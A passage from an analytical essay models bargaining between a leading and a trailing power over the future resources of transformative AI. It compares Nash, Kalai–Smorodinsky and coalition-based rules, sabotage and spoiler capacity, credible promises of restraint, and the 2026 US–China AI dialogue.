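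The powers could instead divide only the resources they expect to use in, say, the next 20 years, and negotiate again later. Forethought points to the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years and might not have been feasible without that provision. A short deal limits the damage from a mistake, but it does little for a side that is falling further behind. If the first agreement split a tenth of all the resources 70:30 and a later one split the rest 96.5:3.5, the trailing power would end up with about 6% of the total. Both sides might also race to improve their positions before the talks reopened.

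Each power could also install AI systems that would damage its own side if it broke the agreement, but these systems would be as hard to verify as ones programmed to retaliate.

The most ambitious option is a third party strong enough to punish either side. Forethought imagines an impartial military force, built jointly by the United States and China and controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the treaty. Any force able to restrain a superpower would be extremely valuable to capture. Forethought thinks joint design might make the controlling AI tamper-proof and easy to verify, but nobody has built anything like it. The force would also have to be ready before the leading power became too strong to restrain. A less drastic option is for the two countries to merge some functions, as European states did with trade policy and currency, so that each depends on the other. Forethought is unsure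 whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not.

### Sharing technology instead of wealth

A leader could also keep the laggard strong enough to enforce the deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two competitors who build up knowledge through research with uncertain results. Some discoveries turn out to harm both sides when first deployed, and whoever reaches transformative AI first gains a large advantage. In each period, the leader can share some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology.

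Cash payments can't sustain a deal in this model. If the leader makes regular payments, it will stop once it is too far ahead for the laggard to race effectively. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to comply. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

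However, if the rewards for winning are high, the gap sometimes has to be neither too small nor too large for a trailing power to force a deal. When ordinary AI advances are also valuable, a power that is too far behind cannot force the leader to make one. A trailing power that waits until it is desperate may therefore lose both its ability to force a deal and its spoiler capacity.

Stafford and Trager compare the arrangement with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear states share civilian technology with states that give up nuclear weapons. They note that about 40 countries could build such weapons but only nine have. The treaty is an encouraging example of exchanging technology for restraint, although alliances also helped, and the states that gave up nuclear weapons did not receive a share of anyone's arsenal.

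The share formula shows how much technology the leading power might have to give away. If s fell to 0.05, sharing enough to hold p at 0.9 would preserve a share of only 12%. To sustain a 30% share with no spoiler capacity, the leading power would have to keep its rival's chance of winning at 30%, which few governments would knowingly do. Sharing seems more realistic if the leading power also wants to reduce the accident risk from racing, because it then gets something in return for giving up part of its lead.

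### Promising not to use an advantage

A promise to leave a rival alone is much more modest than a promise to share the future. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another state's survival. They model the problem as a signalling game, in which one side knows its own intentions and the other has to infer them:

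1. State A is either restrained or aggressive. Only A knows which, but both sides know the probability of each.
2. A sends a costly signal that it will show restraint.
3. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If it does, the game ends.
4. If B does not attack, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

B prefers peace to fighting, and fighting to letting A exploit the advantage. An aggressive A gains V from exploiting the advantage, and a restrained A gains nothing. Peace is worth zero to both sides.

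The result depends on when A incurs the loss attached to the signal. If A loses m only when it breaks its promise, even an aggressive A will show restraint as long as V is no greater than m, so B has no reason to attack. The penalty keeps the peace in this equilibrium even though B never learns which type of A it faces, since both types send the same signal.

A sacrifice that A makes regardless of what it does later doesn't prove good intentions, because it doesn't change A's choice after A has won. An aggressive A will make the sacrifice to avoid a war and then exploit its advantage. An aggressive A also has more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained one, so any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive type would deter the restrained type too. A sacrifice can prove good intentions only if it would also leave A worse off for a later betrayal.

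A state's intentions may also change once it has overwhelming power. Suppose B would lose c in a war and L if A exploited its advantage. B will accept a promise of restraint only if the chance that a restrained A later turns aggressive is at most c/L. If c is 20 and L, the loss of B's independence, is 100, B could tolerate a chance of up to 20%. Elections and changes of leadership could easily make the danger look greater than that over a decade.

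Damage to its reputation is a weak penalty for a state with a decisive strategic advantage, because it may no longer need other states' cooperation. Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where a third party holds assets that A forfeits if it breaks its word. For example, A could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely. The third party would have to hold the assets for as long as the promise lasted, and A might be able to seize them by force. The assets would also have to be worth enough to deter A from breaking its word, and assets that are valuable today may be trivial to a country transformed by AI.

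The larger the share the leading power promises, the more it gains by breaking its promise. Using Forethought's numbers, it would gain about 2,650 units by reopening the 70:30 deal, far more than the 10 units it could put in escrow now. If it promised only to leave the loser with its present 10 units, breaking the promise would gain it 9 units. Putting its existing assets in escrow would be enough to offset that gain, unless it valued dominance for its own sake.

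That promise of restraint could be enough to prevent an attack, since a trailing power with log utility would no longer have a reason to attempt denial. But it would give the trailing power no part of the prize. It also would not stop a trailing power with linear utility that wants to delay its rival to improve its own chance of winning.

Patell and Guest describe more speculative devices, including weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks and a mechanism that disables key assets if their owner strikes first. Such devices would have to resist deception by both sides, and the owner could secretly build replacements that lack them. If a rival is certain both that the United States will win and that it wants to destroy the rival, Patell and Guest think credible restraint would need a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more optimistic if the rival is unsure, because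 the reassurance then only has to be enough to keep it from going to war.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and judge the probability of war to be low. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the main danger may come from the leading power.

In one of Powell's models, a state may fight because deterring a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. A leading power that already had AGI could be in this position if a rival's spoiler capacity forced it to keep spending on defence and conceding resources. Its lead might also make an attack more likely to succeed.

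Others see more danger from states that are falling behind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a state might take extreme action, possibly nuclear, if it believed it was losing. That belief could be mistaken. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, so even a breakthrough that would not be decisive could provoke an attack.

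I find a low estimate of the probability of open war more convincing. Nuclear retaliation makes war extremely destructive, so by Powell's condition it is worth starting only if the expected shift in power is enormous. A state risks much less with covert sabotage, so the commitment problem may lead to many attempts to slow a rival without leading to war, though some of those attempts could still escalate.

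### When the two sides disagree about p and s

Even an enforceable deal can fail if the two sides disagree about what would happen without it. Suppose sabotage would restart the race at 70:30 odds. The trailing power knows s is 0.5, so it expects 20% from refusing a deal. The leading power thinks s is only 0.1 and will concede no more than 12%, so no division is acceptable to both.

Sabotage that destroys the prize leaves more room for error. With the same beliefs about s, the trailing power would accept as little as 5%, and the leading power would concede up to 19%. The risk of destruction also makes a deal possible when both sides are too optimistic about the race. If the leading power thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and its rival thinks its own chance is 30%, their expectations add up to 120% of the prize. If both put the chance of destruction at one half, those expectations fall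 to 45% and 15%, or 60% in total, which leaves 40% of the prize to bargain over.

A leading power may knowingly risk an attack by making a low offer. Suppose it is unsure whether s is 0.5 or 0.1, and that an attack would not only delay it but also destroy 10 of the 100 units it could otherwise have. If it offers 20%, the trailing power accepts in either case and the leading power keeps 80. If it offers 12%, it keeps 88 if s is 0.1, but if s is 0.5 it is attacked and expects only 70. It should make the lower offer if it thinks there is less than about a 44% chance that s is 0.5. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off.

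The trailing power can't settle the matter by announcing s, because its rival would discount the claim, and proving it might reveal the trailing power's methods. Fearon describes a similar dilemma before the war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence, but it might have ruined its plans by explaining them to the Russians.

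AI may make these disagreements worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles and that our measurements of them are often wrong. A state could also enter a crisis without knowing that a cyber attack had already compromised its systems. Each side might then overestimate its chances even if neither is bluffing.

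### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The Chinese statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel could help each government tell an accident from sabotage, but neither the channel nor an agreement to keep talking divides future resources.

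The two governments may not agree that there is a prize to divide. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If the Chinese government doesn't expect anyone to win a decisive strategic advantage, it would have little reason to make concessions now for a share of what the winner might get.

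## Checking the result under other bargaining rules and with more than two powers

Almost every share calculated so far comes from Nash's formula with two bargainers, but economists have defended other formulas, and a negotiation over AI could include several states. The AI figures below are new calculations with p = 0.9, and those that assume log utility use Forethought's numbers.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

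In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that depends on the best result each side could hope for. Let bL and bT be the highest utilities the leading and trailing powers could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than having no deal. The rule picks the efficient deal that gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(uL − dL) / (bL − dL) = (uT − dT) / (bT − dT)

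With log utility and no spoiler capacity, the leading power's utility is 3.6 without a deal and almost 4 at most, so it can gain at most 0.4. The trailing power's utility could rise from 0.4 to about 3.78, a gain of 3.38. Nash's deal gives the trailing power 11.5% of the resources, which is enough for 79% of its possible gain, while the leader gets 87% of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each power 82% of its possible gain by raising the trailing power's share to about 15%. If the trailing power can threaten denial with s = 0.5, its share is about 38% under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 35% under Nash. Spoiler capacity therefore adds about 23 percentage points to the trailing power's share under both rules.

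When utility is transferable, the two rules give the same deal. The most either side can gain is the whole surplus, so equal fractions of that maximum are equal gains. At s = 0.5, the linear no-deal payoffs are 45 and 5, which leaves a surplus of 50. Each side gets half of it, so the deal is 70:30, as before.

This agreement depends on how we define the best result. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* defines it as the highest payoff from any feasible deal, including deals the other side would refuse. Under that definition, the trailing power would get about 37% instead of 30% with linear utility.

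Limits on the deal also affect the two rules' results differently. Suppose the leading power's legislature would never approve giving away more than half of the resources. Neither rule would have picked such a deal without the limit. Under Nash's rule, the trailing power still gets 35%, because his third condition implies that removing unchosen deals makes no difference. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the limit lowers the most the trailing power could get, and its share falls from 38% to 28%. An analyst who expects domestic limits to influence the talks even when they don't bind has a reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

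The table adds the two other rules that Anbarci and colleagues compared, split-the-surplus and equal sacrifice.

| Rule (log utility) | Trailing power's share without spoiler capacity | With denial at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 11.5% | 35% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 15% | 38% |
| Split-the-surplus | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| Equal sacrifice | 38% | 50% |

The last two rules require both sides to gain, or give up, equal amounts of utility, which makes sense only if we can compare one government's utility with another's. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule don't require that comparison, because changing the units of either side's utility leaves the deal unchanged. They are therefore safer choices when utility isn't transferable, and it is somewhat reassuring that they give such similar shares.

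### Other choices of disagreement point

We can also keep Nash's formula but change the disagreement point, which Nash set using optimal threats. It could instead be the equilibrium of the game the sides would play without a deal, or the payoffs each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the earlier example with sabotage and punishment, these lead to different deals.

| Disagreement point | No-deal payoffs | Deal (leading:trailing) |
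|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without a deal | (90, 10) | 90:10 |
| Optimal threats | (40, −10) | 75:25 |
| Guaranteed minimums | (45, 4) | 70.5:29.5 |

The leading power can guarantee itself 45 by doing nothing further, even if its rival sabotages. The trailing power can guarantee itself 4 by acquiescing, even if its rival punishes it. But these payoffs can't occur together, since the trailing power would have to sabotage and acquiesce at the same time.

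Kohlberg and Neyman explain why this is a poor way to measure threats. In one of their examples, two players can share a total of 6. Without a deal, the first would get 1 and the second would get 5, but the first can wreck the game and leave both with nothing. Optimal threats lead to a 3:3 split, and guaranteed minimums lead to 3.5:2.5. If wrecking the game left the first player with −1 instead of 0, its share would fall to 2.5 under optimal threats but stay at 3.5 under guaranteed minimums. Similarly, in the AI example, if sabotage followed by punishment left the trailing power with −30 instead of −10, its share would fall from 25 to 15 under optimal threats but stay at 29.5 under guaranteed minimums. A rule that leaves out the harm a threat does to the side making it will therefore exaggerate the value of spoiler capacity.

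In the earlier example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the threatened player's payoff fell from 4 to 2.5 when optimal threats replaced the equilibrium. Using guaranteed minimums instead, which the paper doesn't calculate, would reduce it to 2 and give the threatening player a payoff of 5.

*Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, a Brown University working paper by Ray and Vohra (2024), describes another rule, which treats each side's no-deal payoff as an outside option. The formula then maximises the product of the two shares themselves, as long as neither side gets less than its outside option. With linear utility and no spoiler capacity, the deal is still 90:10. At s = 0.25, the leading power's outside option falls to 67.5 and the deal becomes 67.5:32.5. At s = 0.5, the deal is 50:50. Spoiler capacity is worth more under this rule because it lowers the leader's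 outside option, the only thing keeping the leader's share above half. But the calculation assumes that neither side gains anything during the talks, so it poorly describes a race that continues during negotiations.

### Bargaining rules that ignore threats

Anbarci and colleagues found that similar sides spend less on arms when threats carry less weight in bargaining. Governments might also spend less if they gave threats less weight. Would a trailing power then still have a reason to build spoiler capacity?

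Whether the result holds under another bargaining rule depends on which threats that rule excludes. If the disagreement point is the equilibrium without a deal, the rule excludes only threats that the trailing power would not want to carry out. A trailing power with log utility would therefore still gain from a capacity for denial, and one with linear utility would still gain from a capacity for delay.

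The incentive would disappear entirely only if the two powers bargained as if sabotage were impossible. Such a rule can hold only if it gives the trailing power at least as much as it could get by refusing. With log utility it does, because the 11.5% deal has a utility of 3.06, while refusing and attempting denial at s = 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.7. With linear utility, the trailing power would get 10% under the rule. It would reject that if it had an even chance of restarting the race at 70:30 odds, because it would then expect 20% from refusing.

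It is also hard to decide what counts as a threat. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* points out that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome we treat as the default. Sabotage is a threat if the default is an undisturbed race, but if the default is the present position, with 10 units each, both sabotage and racing for dominance are threats. A leading power that asks its rival to bargain without threats should therefore expect the rival to ask it to stop racing. A rule that ignored both threats would divide the future equally.

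### A second trailing power

Now suppose there are two trailing powers, A and B. Without a deal or sabotage, the leading power has a 90% chance of winning and A and B each have a 5% chance. Utility is linear, and all three powers must consent to any deal. If the talks fail, there is a 50% chance that sabotage destroys the prize, so the no-deal payoffs are 45%, 2.5% and 2.5% of the prize's value.

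For three bargainers, Nash's formula maximises the product of all three gains. With transferable utility, they therefore split the surplus of 50 equally. The leading power gets about 62% and each trailing power about 19%. Together, the trailing powers get 38%, whereas a single trailing power with the same total odds and s would get 30%.

The trailing side's threat is no stronger than before, but that side now has two of the three vetoes, so it gets two-thirds of the surplus instead of half. The leading side could gain from an extra veto too. If there were one trailing power, and every deal also needed the consent of an ally that made the leader's chips, the leader and its ally would get 78% between them.

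The example holds the total chance of successful sabotage at 50%. If each trailing power had its own independent 50% chance, the total would be 75%, and the leading power would get only 47.5%.

The choice of rule matters again if A and B are close allies. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* criticises Kalai–Smorodinsky because two players with the same goal get no more for that goal than one player would. Suppose A and B care only about their combined share. Nash's rule still gives them 38%, but Kalai–Smorodinsky gives them 30%, the same as a single bargainer. For states, this seems to favour Kalai–Smorodinsky, since an alliance shouldn't get a larger part of the future just because its members bargain separately.

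### Threats by groups of powers

With three powers, any two might act together against the third. In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, Myerson (1978) extends threat games to this situation. Every group of players chooses a joint threat, and a "settlement function" turns the threats into a final outcome. Myerson gives two axioms that only one settlement function satisfies when utility is transferable. That function is closely related to the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it adds to the groups it could join.

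Kohlberg and Neyman offer a simpler formula based on similar ideas. For each group of players, we calculate the largest lead in total payoff that it could secure over everyone outside it. To find a player's share, we average these leads over all groups of the same size that include the player, then average the results across sizes.

Suppose either trailing power can carry out the sabotage alone. The leading power alone has a lead of 45 − 5 = 40. If it joins with A, then B can still carry out the sabotage, so the pair's lead is 47.5 − 2.5 = 45. All three together have 100. The average of 40, 45 and 100 is about 62, the same share as under Nash's formula. The result depends on who can carry out the sabotage, even with s fixed at 0.5.

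| Who can carry out the sabotage | Leading power | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| A alone | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| Either A or B alone | 62% | 19% | 19% |
| Only A and B together | 77% | 12% | 12% |

If A already has spoiler capacity, B can raise its own share from 4% to 19% by building its own, even if this makes successful sabotage no more likely. Half of B's gain comes out of A's share. Several trailing powers could therefore build more spoiler programmes than are useful to them as a group.

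Splitting up helps the trailing side only if each power can spoil the prize alone. If the trailing powers have to act together to spoil it, their combined share is 23%, less than the 30% a single trailing power would get. Kohlberg and Neyman find a similar pattern with regulators who can block a large number of building projects. A single regulator gets about 25% of the projects' value in side payments. Two regulators get about 42% between them if every project needs both approvals, but only about 8% if either approval is enough.

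### If the leader can settle with one rival

A deal among all three may fail because two of them prefer to settle without the third. In a three-player example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Nash's formula gives payoffs of 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two players could get 5 each by dealing only with each other. The Nash deal is therefore outside the core, which is the set of deals that no group could improve on for all its members by settling separately.

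For the AI case, suppose that sabotage needs both trailing powers. The leading power can then protect itself by settling with either one, and the pair would have a 95% chance of winning. Under the most demanding test, the core, neither trailing power can get more than 5%, because the leading power and the other rival could exclude it and share 95% between them. The only deal in the core that gives each trailing power as much as 5% is 90:5:5, so their spoiler capacity adds nothing.

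Ray and Vohra use a weaker test. They argue that a group's threat should be a deal its members would reach by bargaining. In their example, three players can share 1, and the first two can get 0.8 without the third. If those two could threaten any division of the 0.8, the deal would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. But if they bargained alone, they would split the 0.8 equally, so their only credible threat is 0.4 each. Giving one of them 0.4 is enough to keep that player from leaving, and the other two players then get 0.3 each.

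In the AI case, the leading power and A would have 95 units to divide. Starting from 45 and 2.5 respectively, they would settle on about 69 and 26. The leading power could make the same deal with B, so it has no reason to settle separately if a three-way deal gives it 69%. The trailing powers then get about 16% each, and their combined share of 31% is almost exactly what a single trailing power would get.

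The formulas differ because they model different kinds of group threat. In Ray and Vohra's model, a group threatens to leave for a better deal, with no stated effect on the players left behind. In Kohlberg and Neyman's formula, a group can also gain by harming outsiders. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula is better if the analyst mainly wants to know who could sabotage whom, while Ray and Vohra's is better if the leading power is seeking a separate deal with some of its rivals.

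A separate peace is useful to the leading power only if it stops the sabotage. If B could still act alone after being left out, the leading power and A would together expect 47.5, no more than they would have without any deal. The three-way split would then go back to 62:19:19.

### Findings that survive the changes

In all these variants, spoiler capacity raises the trailing side's combined share as long as the leading power expects its rivals to use it and can't neutralise it by settling with only one of them. If there are only two powers and they value resources in the same way, the trailing power never gets more than half.

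The size of the gain is much less certain. With log utility and denial at s = 0.5, it ranges from about 2 to 23 percentage points across the four bargaining rules. With linear utility and two trailing powers, their combined share at s = 0.5 ranges from 10% to 38%, depending on who can spoil alone and whether the leader can make a separate deal.
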